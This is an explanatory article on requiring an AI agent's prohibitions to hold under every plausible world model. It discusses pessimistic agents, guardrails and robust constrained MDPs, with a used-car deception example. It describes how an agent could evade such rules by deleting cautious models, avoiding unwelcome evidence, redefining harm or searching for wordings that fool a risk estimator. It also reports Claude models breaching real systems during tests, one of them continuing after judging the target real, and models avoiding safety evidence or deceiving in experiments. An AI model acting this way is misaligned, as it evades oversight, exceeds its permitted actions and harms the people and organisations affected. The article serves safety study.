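# Requiring prohibitions to hold under every plausible world model

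## What does it mean for a prohibition to hold under every plausible world model?

An artificial agent that plans ahead relies on a *world model*, a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe, given what it has observed and done so far. If the agent's designers forbid it to cause some harm, it needs a world model to work out which actions would cause that harm. But two models that fit the evidence about equally well can disagree about whether the same action is harmless or breaks the prohibition. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed permitting an action only if it is acceptable under every world model that remains plausible given the evidence.

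Economists and operations researchers have planned for the worst plausible case for decades. Two more recent lines of work apply the idea to agents that might do serious damage. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, defined a *pessimistic agent*, which chooses whatever does best assuming an unfavourable plausible model is true. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, derived upper bounds on the probability of harm for use in a *guardrail*, which checks each action beforehand and blocks it if its estimated probability of harm is too high.

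### A car, a buyer and three models

Take an agent that answers enquiries for a used-car dealer and has orders not to deceive anyone. The car on offer was in a collision two years ago, and a garage repaired it. The agent is considering the message "It passed its inspection in March", which is true. Whether it deceives depends on what the buyer believes, and the agent cannot observe that. It has three models:

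- The *informed buyer* has read the car's history report and knows about the collision.
- The *hasty buyer* has skimmed the report but will ask before paying.
- The *trusting buyer* has read nothing, and takes a passed inspection to mean that the car has never been in a collision.

These are small pieces of world models, and a real one would have to predict much more, though not everything. *World Models*, a survey of the field (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), describes a world model as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes in response to an agent's actions, and adds that it need not be "a complete ontology of reality". An *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. The three models here share an ontology that contains buyers, messages, cars and beliefs. A model that forecast payments from earlier clicks and payments would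 have a different one. It might predict sales very well, but it would contain no beliefs, so the word "deceive" would have nothing to refer to, a problem researchers call an ontological crisis.

If the models contain beliefs, the prohibition can be expressed as a *harm variable* $H$. Each world model defines $H$, which equals 1 if the agent has violated the prohibition and 0 otherwise. Here, $H = 1$ if the message leads the buyer to believe something false about the car.

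The agent also needs weights. A *prior* is the weight it gives each model before it takes its observations into account, and a *posterior* is the weight afterwards. Say that it starts with a third on each model, and that the buyer then claims to have looked at the history report. That reply has probability 0.6 if the buyer is informed, 0.3 if hasty and 0.1 if trusting (people do say such things without having looked). Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability that the model gave to the observation, then rescales the products so that they sum to one:

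$$w(\nu \mid h) \propto w(\nu)\, P_\nu(h)$$

where $\nu$ is a world model and $h$ is the history of observations and actions. With equal priors, the posteriors are simply 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The *plausible set* contains the models whose posterior weight is high enough for them to count in the decision. The designer chooses the threshold. Cohen and Hutter add models in order of weight until the total passes a fixed fraction, while Bengio and colleagues compare each model's weight with that of the more likely ones. For the car example, a cut-off of 0.05 is sufficient, and the set includes all three models.

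### Three verdicts on one message

Now give each model a probability that the message misleads the buyer, and let the agent's threshold be 0.1.

| World model | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed buyer | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| Hasty buyer | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Trusting buyer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.060 |

An agent that consults only its most probable model finds a harm probability of 0.01 and sends the message. An agent that uses the posterior average, which is the sum of the last column, gets 0.072 and also sends it. The *worst-case rule* judges the action by the model in the plausible set that assigns the highest probability of harm. That probability is 0.6, so the agent can't send the message and must write a different one.

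Judging by the most probable model is the hardest of the three to defend, because it ignores the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct. Even if harm were certain under the trusting-buyer model, the result would still be 0.01.

Averaging the probability of harm across the models is a serious alternative. If the agent's weights are well calibrated, so that one buyer in ten who sends such a reply is trusting, then over many such conversations about 7 per cent of these messages will deceive someone, which is under the limit. But if this buyer is the trusting one, the probability of deceiving them is 0.6, six times the limit, and the average permits the message only because the two models that predict less harm outweigh the correct one. With the harm probabilities in the table, and the other two models keeping their two-to-one ratio, the average does not reach 0.1 until the trusting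 buyer has a weight of about 0.15. The verdict therefore depends on whether the true weight is nearer 0.10 or 0.15, and priors are rarely accurate enough to settle that.

Bengio and colleagues describe the same contrast with a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits the data, one of whom is right without anyone knowing which. Averaging amounts to a vote, which goes wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Listening to the member who predicts the most harm cannot go wrong in that direction, since the highest estimate in the room is at least as high as the correct one. In symbols, if the true model $\mu$ belongs to the plausible set $\mathcal{M}_t$, then

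$$P_\mu(H=1 \mid h_t, a) \;\le\; \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} P_\nu(H=1 \mid h_t, a)$$

for every action $a$. Nothing deeper than that makes the rule safe, and the "if" carries nearly all the weight. It rests on the *true-model assumption*, that the process generating the data is among the models considered and has a prior weight above zero. Even then the true model can fall out of the plausible set after a run of unrepresentative observations, which is why the bounds of Bengio and colleagues hold only with some probability.

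The inequality bounds harm from above but doesn't prevent the estimate from being far too high. If the buyer is informed, the agent has withheld a message with only a one in a hundred risk of harm. Evidence can correct this. Suppose the buyer then mentions the repaired door. An informed buyer would do so with probability 0.5, a hasty one with probability 0.2 and a trusting one with probability 0.001. The posteriors become roughly 0.83, 0.17 and 0.0003. The trusting buyer drops out of the plausible set, and the highest remaining estimate of harm is 0.02, so the agent may send its message.

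### The rule as a formula

An agent usually chooses a *policy*, a way of picking an action after every possible history, and it has a reward to maximise as well as a prohibition to respect. In the car case the reward would be the dealer's commission. Written out in full, the requirement is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[\text{total reward}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} P^{\pi}_{\nu}(H=1 \mid h_t) \le \theta$$

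where $\pi$ is the policy and $\theta$ the threshold. The agent computes the expected reward in the ordinary way, from its best estimate of the world, and applies the worst case only to the harm. Reward has no say in whether a policy is admissible. A commission ten times larger would leave the message just as blocked.

"Never deceive" suggests a threshold of $\theta = 0$. But a probabilistic model seldom gives any event a probability of exactly zero, so that threshold would rule out practically every message, and a working agent needs a small positive one. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent which takes 25 actions, each with a harm probability of 0.1, causes the harm at some point with probability $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 0.93. A limit on each action is therefore much weaker than the same limit on a whole course of conduct, and a prohibition meant to last needs either a tiny limit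 per action or a limit on the total probability of harm.

### A worst case over harm, and a worst case over reward

A rule that sounds almost the same behaves quite differently. The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter has no harm variable. It chooses

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t)$$

where $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. The caution now applies to reward, and it protects a prohibition only if violations lower the reward in some plausible model.

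In the car example, the reward is now 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, and the agent can also send a message that mentions the collision, after which the buyer buys with probability 0.4 under every model. After the shorter message, a misled buyer always buys, and one who is not misled buys half the time. The shorter message therefore has an expected reward of just over 0.5 with the informed and the hasty buyer. With the trusting buyer, who is misled with probability 0.6, it is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. Its worst case is just over 0.5, compared with 0.4 for full disclosure, so the pessimistic agent sends the shorter message, which the worst-case rule over harm would have blocked. Pessimism makes no difference here because deceiving the buyer increases the expected reward.

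Suppose we add a fourth plausible model, in which a misled buyer finds out and returns the car. Under that model the shorter message earns only $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, so its worst case falls below 0.4. The agent now discloses the collision because one model penalises the violation, even though no one has defined deception.

Cohen and Hutter observe that designers could program an agent to avoid every bad outcome if they could list them all, but that they cannot do so in a complex environment. Their approach is appealing because it doesn't need such a list. Their safety proof relies on a model that matches the true environment until the unwanted event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. If the plausible set includes such a model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero. Otherwise, this argument gives no protection. Their approach therefore needs a set of models broad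 enough to include one in which the harm leads to low reward, whereas a prohibition that must hold under every plausible model needs a definition of harm in each one.

Taking the worst case over reward also leads to different errors than taking it over harm. An agent that takes the worst case over reward will avoid an innocent advertising campaign if some plausible model predicts that it will fail, because wasting the budget and deceiving a customer both mean low reward. Taking the worst case over harm wouldn't rule out a campaign just because it might fail.

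A designer can use both. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) describe two objectives for simulated robots. The first applies the worst case only to the constraint, as in the formula above, but with a running cost in place of a harm probability. The second applies it to the reward as well. They recommend the first when changes in the environment are likely to affect the constraint much more than the reward, as is the case for most prohibitions worth writing down.

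### Where the idea comes from

The idea of judging a choice by its worst case over a set of probabilities entered economics through a puzzle about bets. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986; journal version 1989) begins with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, black or red, in unknown proportion. A correct guess at the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. People tend to be indifferent between the colours in either urn, but they prefer to bet on urn A whichever colour they name. No single probability of drawing black from urn B explains this, because preferring urn A for black implies that black has a probability below one half in urn B, preferring it for red implies the same of red, and the two probabilities must sum to one.

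Gilboa and Schmeidler explain this by proposing that people hold a set of priors about urn B and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set, a rule called *maxmin expected utility*. Someone who thinks that anywhere from 40 to 60 of the balls could be black will value either bet on urn B at $40 (counting utility in dollars) and either bet on urn A at $50. Their theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when the rule reproduces those preferences for some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors. Two of the axioms depart from the classical theory. One assumes aversion to uncertainty, and the other restricts the usual independence condition to mixtures with a constant prospect. The theorem does not specify which priors belong in the set.

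Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, addressed that gap and extended the idea to sequences of decisions. The standard model for these is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and a table of probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Analysts estimate the table from data, and the best policy can be very sensitive to errors in it. A *robust Markov decision process* replaces each entry of the table with a set of possible distributions, and values a policy by its minimum expected reward over those sets. Iyengar built the sets from statistical confidence regions, so an analyst can choose the confidence level. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, showed that for suitable sets the robust calculation takes almost no more computation than the ordinary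 one.

Iyengar's results depend on a condition he calls rectangularity, which means that the distribution that applies at one step does not limit which one can apply at the next. In the car example, the buyer could then be trusting when reading one message and informed when reading another. Under the worst-case rule over world models, by contrast, each model is a complete hypothesis about the buyer and holds throughout. Iyengar warns that rectangularity is not always appropriate.

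None of this work included a prohibition. Separate work on *constrained* Markov decision processes had the agent maximise reward while keeping its expected total cost under a budget, but assumed that the transition table was known. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020) noted that learning algorithms based on robust processes had ignored safety constraints, and combined robust and constrained processes in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*. Their agent keeps the worst-case cumulative cost over a set of transition tables within the budget. The general form of a robust constrained process reduces to an ordinary constrained process when the set contains only one table, and to an ordinary robust process when there are no constraints.

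### Why a change of ontology falls outside these methods

The robust constrained process looks very much like the formula for the worst-case rule, and it is tempting to treat the problem as solved. But the uncertainty in it is of one particular kind. Russel and colleagues admit every distribution within a certain distance of the estimated one, and set that distance for each state $s$ and action $a$ at

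$$\psi_{s,a} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n_{s,a}} \log \frac{S A\, 2^{S}}{\delta}}$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n_{s,a}$ is how often the data contain that action in that state, and $\delta$ sets the confidence level. With ten states, five actions and $\delta = 0.05$, a hundred observations give a distance of about 0.53 on a scale that runs to 2, and ten thousand give about 0.05.

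The formula includes the number of states, so an analyst must know what the states are before computing how uncertain to be. Costs are also assigned to states, and every table in the set uses the same states. The same situations therefore count as harmful in every model, and only their probabilities differ. Mankowitz and colleagues varied the length of a simulated walker's thigh and the mass of a pole balanced on a cart. The thigh or pole still exists after any such change, and the constraint still refers to it. The agent at the car dealer's could face two models that differ in what they represent, one that includes beliefs and one that includes only clicks and payments. Adjusting probabilities cannot capture that difference.

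The formula also needs observations of every action in every state, and Cohen and Hutter object to robust methods for this reason. A transition table can be approximately right everywhere only if someone has explored everywhere, including the failures the agent is supposed to avoid. If a kind of failure has never occurred, the data contain no information about it, and the table may not even have a row for it.

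A designer could try to avoid this problem by pooling the states of all the candidate models into one list. That works if somebody knows all the candidates in advance, but most of the listed states would still have no data. More recent work has loosened other assumptions but still assumes a shared set of states. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) does not depend on rectangularity, but its models are still transition tables over one such set. *Fuz-RL* (2026) places an uncertainty radius around one nominal transition model, and *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) defines a robust process as an ordinary one in which only the transition function is uncertain.

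Cohen and Hutter drop the assumption that world models share the same states. Their world models take in the whole history of actions, observations and rewards and return probabilities for the next observation and reward, but their internal workings can differ. Bengio and colleagues likewise do not assume that the agent observes a state that sums up everything relevant. A model that includes beliefs and one that includes only clicks can therefore both be in the plausible set, because both predict the same stream of data. But the models no longer share a list of harmful states, so the harm variable must be defined separately in each one.

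## Why would this stop an agent from profiting by a convenient world model?

If each world model has its own definition of harm, an agent with any influence over which model it acts on can easily evade a prohibition by acting on one in which the forbidden act does no harm.

In 2026, AI models came close to profiting by a convenient world model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which versions of Claude, its AI model, gained access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. According to Qazinform's *Claude mistakes real internet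 for simulation, breaches systems of three organizations*, the model at first recognised this as a real cyberattack, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that in two of the four runs, the model wrongly concluded that the testers had included the company on purpose.

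Both conclusions let the task continue, but they are weak evidence of a motive because the false belief came from the testers. Opus 4.7 also kept attacking after determining that its target was probably real, and no choice of world model explains that.

### The most cautious model decides

Suppose the car dealer's agent has two models of a buyer and may not send a message if the probability that it misleads the buyer is above 0.1. For a certain message, that probability is 0.3 under model A and 0.02 under model B. Only an agent that acts on B can send the message, so switching from A to B may be worth a commission. The agent could make this switch without planning to. If its training rewards sales, that training will tend to preserve habits of prediction that lead to more sales, including relying on B.

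Under the worst-case rule, the switch gains nothing, because the highest estimate in the set decides and a larger set can't have a lower maximum:

$$\mathcal{M} \subseteq \mathcal{M}' \;\Rightarrow\; \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}'} P_\nu(H=1 \mid h, a) \;\ge\; \max_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} P_\nu(H=1 \mid h, a)$$

Adding a model C that puts the probability of harm at 0.001 leaves the maximum at 0.3, and so would adding a thousand more models like it. The average, however, falls. With equal weights, it drops from 0.16 to 0.107 with C, and to 0.08 with a second model like C, at which point an averaging agent sends the message.

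Removing A lowers the maximum to 0.02, and the message goes out. An agent under the worst-case rule therefore has no reason to adopt permissive models, but it has a strong reason to get rid of cautious ones.

This argument doesn't depend on the true-model assumption, because adopting C would gain the agent nothing even if A were wrong about every buyer. But it also doesn't show that the agent is safe. If all the agent's models are permissive and wrong, it gains nothing from adding another, but it can already deceive people. The argument does require that the agent cannot lower A's estimate or remove A from the set, so the agent must not control which models are in the set, which evidence it gathers, or how a model defines harm.

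### Striking a model off the list

The crudest way around the requirement is to delete A, the model with the trusting buyer, perhaps by arguing that nobody so trusting would buy a used car. Raising the cut-off works just as well. A had a posterior weight of 0.1 in the earlier example, so an agent that could raise the cut-off from 0.05 to 0.15 would drop A without having to argue against it. Evidence should be able to remove a model, or the agent would stay cautious forever, but the agent's preferences should not. So someone has to settle the candidate models, their priors and the cut-off before the agent has a stake in the outcome.

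The argument also assumes that existing models remain in the plausible set when a new one is added. If membership depends on relative weight, adding enough permissive models can push a cautious model's weight below the cut-off.

Computing the maximum is also difficult. No realistic agent can consult every plausible model, so it has to search for the most cautious one, and a search that misses A has the same effect as deleting it. Bengio and colleagues list this search among their open problems. They also ask how to ensure that an agent proposing actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Suppose a neural network estimates the highest probability of harm but badly underestimates it for one wording in 200, and the errors are independent. An agent that tries 1,000 wordings of the same misleading message has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes,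 even though neither the set of models nor the true maximum has changed.

### Leaving the file unread

Selective evidence is harder to prevent, because the agent can do all its calculations correctly. Suppose A has a weight of 0.04, B has the remaining 0.96, and the cut-off is 0.05. A is just outside the set, so the agent may send the message. The dealer keeps a file of complaints, which contains one about a similar message with probability 0.9 if A is correct and 0.1 if B is correct.

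The agent can work out what reading the file would do. It would find a complaint with probability $0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.96 \times 0.1 = 0.132$, which would raise A's weight to $0.036 / 0.132$, or about 0.27. A would then enter the set and block the message. Otherwise A's weight would fall and A would stay out of the set. So the agent can lose a commission by reading the file but can never gain one. An agent that only maximises expected reward never expects to lose by looking at free information, but this one can, because the prohibition is separate from its reward.

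If A is already in the set, the agent may instead be tempted to remove it by running test after test and stopping as soon as a streak of results pushes A below the cut-off. Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the true model never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. So if A is true and has a prior of 0.1, the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever pushing A below a cut-off of 0.001, whenever it chooses to stop. With a cut-off of 0.05, the same bound is 50 per cent. The bound holds only if the agent updates on every result it obtains, and it does not help if A started outside the set and the agent never opened the file.

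Language models do sometimes act without checking the available safety evidence. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, gave GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decisions about launching systems in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. The models could inspect safety evidence before launching, but didn't have to. Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96 per cent of runs and o3 in 48 per cent, with the other two in between.

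A follow-up on 50 selected scenarios separated the possible reasons. All four models always inspected when the evidence was free and created no obligations. Charging 60 points for it cut the rate to 72 per cent for Opus 4.8, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 18 per cent for o3, which might be ordinary thrift. Tafveez also tested a more informative condition, in which the evidence was free but the model had to fix any problem it found, with possible delay or cancellation. o3 inspected only 40 per cent of the time in that condition, but 86 per cent when the duty remained and the threat of cancellation was removed. So o3 seems to have avoided evidence that endangered its payoff, as an agent would avoid the complaints file. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern much more weakly, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 inspected every time in both conditions.

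None of the explanations for skipping the report mentioned a wish not to know. Tafveez cautions that this doesn't rule out such a motive, partly because the classifier counted any explanation that compared payoffs as expected-value reasoning. The results also vary with the wording. In the main benchmark, inspection was more common when the prompt included a warning that asking for the report might lead to cancellation than when the retrieval cost was high. The prompts offered the evidence outright, whereas an agent at work would first have to notice that it was missing.

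None of these models was following a worst-case rule, so the experiment shows a tendency that such a rule would have to withstand. A lower cut-off would help, because A would then count from the start. A designer could also require the agent to read the file before sending any message of this kind.

### Changing a definition

An agent could redefine harm in A without changing the list or the evidence. Suppose the agent can revise $H$ inside A so that a message counts as harmful only if it contains a false sentence, rather than whenever it misleads the buyer. "It passed its inspection in March" is true, so A's probability of harm drops from 0.3 to zero and the maximum falls to 0.02. A's predictions stay the same, including that the message will mislead three in ten such buyers, so no test of them would reveal the change.

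Treating each reading of the prohibition as a separate model makes the argument valid again, because adding the lenient reading to the strict one can't lower the maximum. Bengio and colleagues likewise note that keeping a probability distribution over interpretations of a safety specification protects a system from committing to the wrong one. The agent must still be unable to overwrite the strict reading or tamper with the record it uses to learn whether harm has occurred.

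### An agent that cannot imagine the risk

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that learns from experience and does whatever its beliefs make most rewarding, rather than planning for the worst case. The agent can only consider a certain range of models, which are *misspecified* if the true process lies outside that range. Its beliefs settle on the models that best fit the data its own actions produce. An action is in equilibrium if the data it produces support beliefs that justify repeating it. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo developed this framework in economics, along with a looser notion, *rationalizable* actions, which covers everything that can persist in the long run, including cycles.

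In one of the paper's examples, an assistant can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The assistant assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability $q$, correcting wins it with probability $1-q$. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 for agreeing and 0.8 for correcting. An assistant that always agrees wins approval 60 per cent of the time and infers that correcting would win it only 40 per cent of the time, so it keeps agreeing and never collects the evidence that would show its mistake.

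The model of deception works in a similar way. Honesty pays $V_H$ for certain. Deception pays $V_S$ if it succeeds and $V_F$ if someone detects it, with $V_S > V_H > V_F$. The agent can believe in any detection probability $q$ between $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$, and it prefers deception whenever $q$ is below

$$q_{\text{crit}} = \frac{V_S - V_H}{V_S - V_F}$$

With payoffs of 100 for successful deception, 10 for honesty and −100 for failed deception, deception and honesty have equal expected payoffs when the probability of failure is 0.45. Xu and colleagues assume that the true probability is higher, so honesty is the better choice. An agent learns how often deception fails only by deceiving. If it deceives, its belief moves to the value in its range closest to the true probability. If it never does, it can keep any belief in the range.

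If the whole range lies below $q_{\text{crit}}$, the agent deceives indefinitely, which Xu and colleagues call locked-in deception. Suppose the agent can't imagine a risk above 0.1. Even if every attempt fails, its estimate can't rise past 0.1, where deception still appears to earn 80 points on average. If the range straddles $q_{\text{crit}}$, the result is brittle alignment, where honesty is an equilibrium only because an honest agent gathers no evidence about detection. Its belief might be pessimistic enough to keep it honest or optimistic enough to tempt it to deceive, and nothing it observes contradicts either. If the whole range lies above $q_{\text{crit}}$, the result is robust safety, because no belief open to the agent can justify deception.

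Xu and colleagues conclude that behaviour depends on the range of beliefs the agent can form, and not on the true chance of detection. This is correct in the two extreme cases, where a sufficiently pessimistic agent stays honest even if deception never fails, and a sufficiently optimistic agent keeps deceiving even if deception always fails. In the middle case, however, the true chance of detection also matters, because by their own analysis deception becomes an equilibrium once that chance falls below $q_{\text{crit}}$.

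Xu and colleagues' robust agent can't benefit from a permissive model because its range contains none. An agent under the worst-case rule can't benefit from one either, but its range may include permissive models, which have no effect as long as one cautious model remains. Comparing the robust agent with one that always assumes the highest risk in its range, over the three ranges used in Xu and colleagues' experiments, shows the difference.

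| Range of beliefs about detection | Agent of Xu and colleagues | Agent that assumes the highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | Deceives | Deceives |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | May do either | Honest |
| 0.9 to 1 | Honest | Honest |

In the middle row, deception has a worst-case value of $0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 100 = -20$, well below the 10 points for honesty. One cautious belief is enough to make the worst-case agent choose honesty, whereas Xu and colleagues' agent needs every belief to be cautious. Neither agent is safe in the top row, which shows the set after someone has removed the cautious models.

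The second difference, which matters more for prohibitions, is that the risk in this model is detection, which harms the agent, and the model leaves out the deceived person. Raising the prize for successful deception from 100 to 2,000 raises $q_{\text{crit}}$ from 0.45 to about 0.95, so a range from 0.9 to 1 no longer guarantees honesty. A worst-case rule over harm wouldn't depend on the size of the prize. It would also block a deception that nobody could detect, provided the models define harm as deceiving someone.

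Xu and colleagues propose engineering an agent's beliefs directly, for example with a risk-assessment module that can't output a probability of failure below some floor. If the floor applied equally to honest and deceptive actions, it would give the agent little reason to prefer honesty. So someone has to identify the deceptive actions first, and an agent that could reclassify them as honest would avoid the floor.

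The experiments are less persuasive than the theory. Six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, played 50 rounds of a game in which they could exploit a security flaw or report it. The payoffs were those given above, and the models could see the last ten rounds. Xu and colleagues varied the true detection probability from 0 to 1. Optimistic agents exploited the flaw nearly every time, even as detection approached certainty, while pessimistic agents almost never did, even when detection was impossible. Conflicted agents exploited it less as the detection probability rose, but often didn't stop completely when it was above 0.45.

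However, these beliefs came from the system prompt. The optimistic agent's prompt put the risk below 10 per cent and added "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so an agent that ignored failures was following instructions. The pessimistic agent's prompt put the risk above 90 per cent but also included a goal, "Safety is your highest priority", so the agent's honesty could come from either the belief or the goal. The conflicted agents had instructions to estimate the risk from how often detection occurred. After ten honest rounds they had no attempts left in view to count, which may be why some of them started again. A pessimistic prompt without the sentence about safety would have been a fairer test of whether beliefs alone keep a model honest.

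## How does a pessimistic agent avoid harms that nobody specified?

A definition of harm can be incomplete even if designers protect it from tampering. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has no definition of harm. It relies on its reward, a very large class of world models, and a *mentor*, a trusted human or policy that it can ask to choose an action. Cohen and Hutter prove that a pessimistic enough agent will probably never be the first to cause a given event, as long as a program can recognise that event with little enough computation. Catastrophes are nearly always unprecedented, so this protects against many that nobody has thought to describe.

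### Which models the agent consults

At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The class of world models $\mathcal{M}$ has to be countable, meaning that its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that every model can have a prior above zero while the priors sum to one. This requirement excludes little, since programs are finite strings of symbols and so even the class of all models that a program can specify is countable. The proofs also need the true-model assumption.

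The agent adds models to the plausible set, from highest weight to lowest, until their total weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, which sets how pessimistic the agent is. In the car dealer example, the informed, hasty and trusting buyers had weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the set contains only the informed buyer, with $\beta = 0.8$ it also contains the hasty one, and with $\beta = 0.95$ it contains all three. The safety proof depends on the fact that any model with a posterior weight above $1-\beta$ is certain to be in the set. The other models together weigh less than $\beta$, so they can't reach the required total without it.

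The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value over the set. The value of a policy $\pi$ under a model $\nu$ is

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_t) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \,\Big|\, h_t\Big]$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The factor $1-\gamma$ puts the value on a scale from 0 (no reward ever again) to 1 (full reward at every step). The agent repeats the whole calculation at each step with its new weights.

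### When the mentor takes over

A pessimistic agent will avoid most things it hasn't tried, because some plausible model usually predicts they will go badly. On its own, it might never discover that a harmless action yields high reward. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it learn from the mentor. The agent keeps a separate class of models that predict what the mentor would do, and updates their weights only on steps when the mentor acts.

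At every step it draws one world model and one mentor model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight. It works out the value $X$ that the sampled mentor would achieve in the sampled world, and compares this with $Y$, the best worst-case value it can secure by acting for itself. It also draws a positive random number $Z$. It defers to the mentor if

$$X > Y + Z \quad\text{or}\quad Y = 0$$

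Suppose $Z$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If $Y$ is 0.4 and the sampled mentor would earn 0.7, the agent defers when $Z$ is below 0.3, which happens with probability 0.15. If the sampled mentor would earn only 0.3, the agent acts for itself. The agent therefore defers more often when the mentor might gain more over the agent's own cautious plan.

For safety, the agent always defers when $Y = 0$, which means that every policy open to it is worthless under at least one plausible model. To prevent it from deferring indefinitely, the designers must keep every real reward above some small positive amount. The car dealer, for instance, might credit the agent with 0.1 for an enquiry that ends without a sale. In a forum post about Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen says that breaking this rule would undermine the performance results but not the safety results.

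The mentor has an easier job than a supervisor who watches the agent and steps in. The supervisor must recognise a dangerous and possibly complicated sequence of actions in time to stop it, while the mentor only has to be someone who would not carry it out.

### The precedent theorem

An *event* $E$ is any set of histories that end in an action. "The agent has just sent its thousandth message" is an event, and so is "the agent has just done something after which everyone will probably die". $E$ happens when the newest action turns the history into a member of the set, and it is an *unprecedented event* if it has never happened before. Cohen and Hutter call their main safety result the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem:

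$$P(\text{the agent is never the first to cause } E) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

Here $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true environment, and $c_E$ is the ratio of the prior weight of an altered copy of that environment to $w(\mu)$. The probability covers the agent's whole lifetime. If the mentor chooses the action that first causes $E$, that does not count against the agent.

The altered copy, $\mu_E$, makes the same predictions as $\mu$ until $E$ happens, and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Nobody has to write it down, because Cohen and Hutter let $\mathcal{M}$ contain every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory. This includes $\mu_E$ as long as the limits leave enough time and memory to check, at each step, whether $E$ has just happened. For example, if the limit on total running time grows with the cube of the number of steps,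 the time allowed for the check at step $t$ can grow with $t^2$.

Until $E$ happens, the copy and the true model give the same probability to everything the agent sees, so Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor and their ratio stays at $c_E$. If the true model has a weight of 0.5 and $c_E$ is 0.001, the copy has a weight of 0.0005, however long the agent has been running.

The copy stays in the plausible set as long as its weight is above $1-\beta$, so the proof has to show that the true model's weight is unlikely to fall far. For any number $c$, the probability that this weight ever falls to $w(\mu)/c$ or below is at most $1/c$. The same bound limits an agent's chances of discrediting a true model by choosing when to stop testing. It follows from an inequality due to the mathematician Joseph Doob, which Cohen and Hutter explain in terms of trading. One divided by the true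 model's weight behaves like the price of a fair bet, with an expected change of zero at each step. If the price rose by a factor of $c$ more often than one time in $c$, a trader could buy, wait for the rise and sell at an expected profit.

If the copy is in the set, any policy whose next action would cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. If some other policy has a worst-case value above zero, the agent prefers it. If none does, $Y = 0$ and the agent defers to the mentor. The agent can therefore cause $E$ only if the copy drops out of the set, which requires the true model's weight to fall to $(1-\beta)/c_E$ or below. Setting $w(\mu)/c$ equal to this threshold gives the bound.

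A corollary covers plans that use $E$ as a means to something else. While the copy is in the set, no plan has a positive worst-case value from the moment it causes $E$, so the agent has nothing to gain from causing it.

### How close to 1 must β be?

Take $w(\mu) = 0.01$ and $c_E = 0.001$, so that the copy starts with a weight of 0.00001. If the designers can tolerate a 5 per cent chance of failure, they need

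$$\frac{1-\beta}{0.001 \times 0.01} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-\beta \le 0.0000005$$

That is 5 in 10 million, or a $\beta$ of at least 0.9999995. With $\beta = 0.99$, the fraction in the theorem is 1,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A 99 per cent pessimistic agent might still avoid $E$, but this proof gives no reason to expect it.

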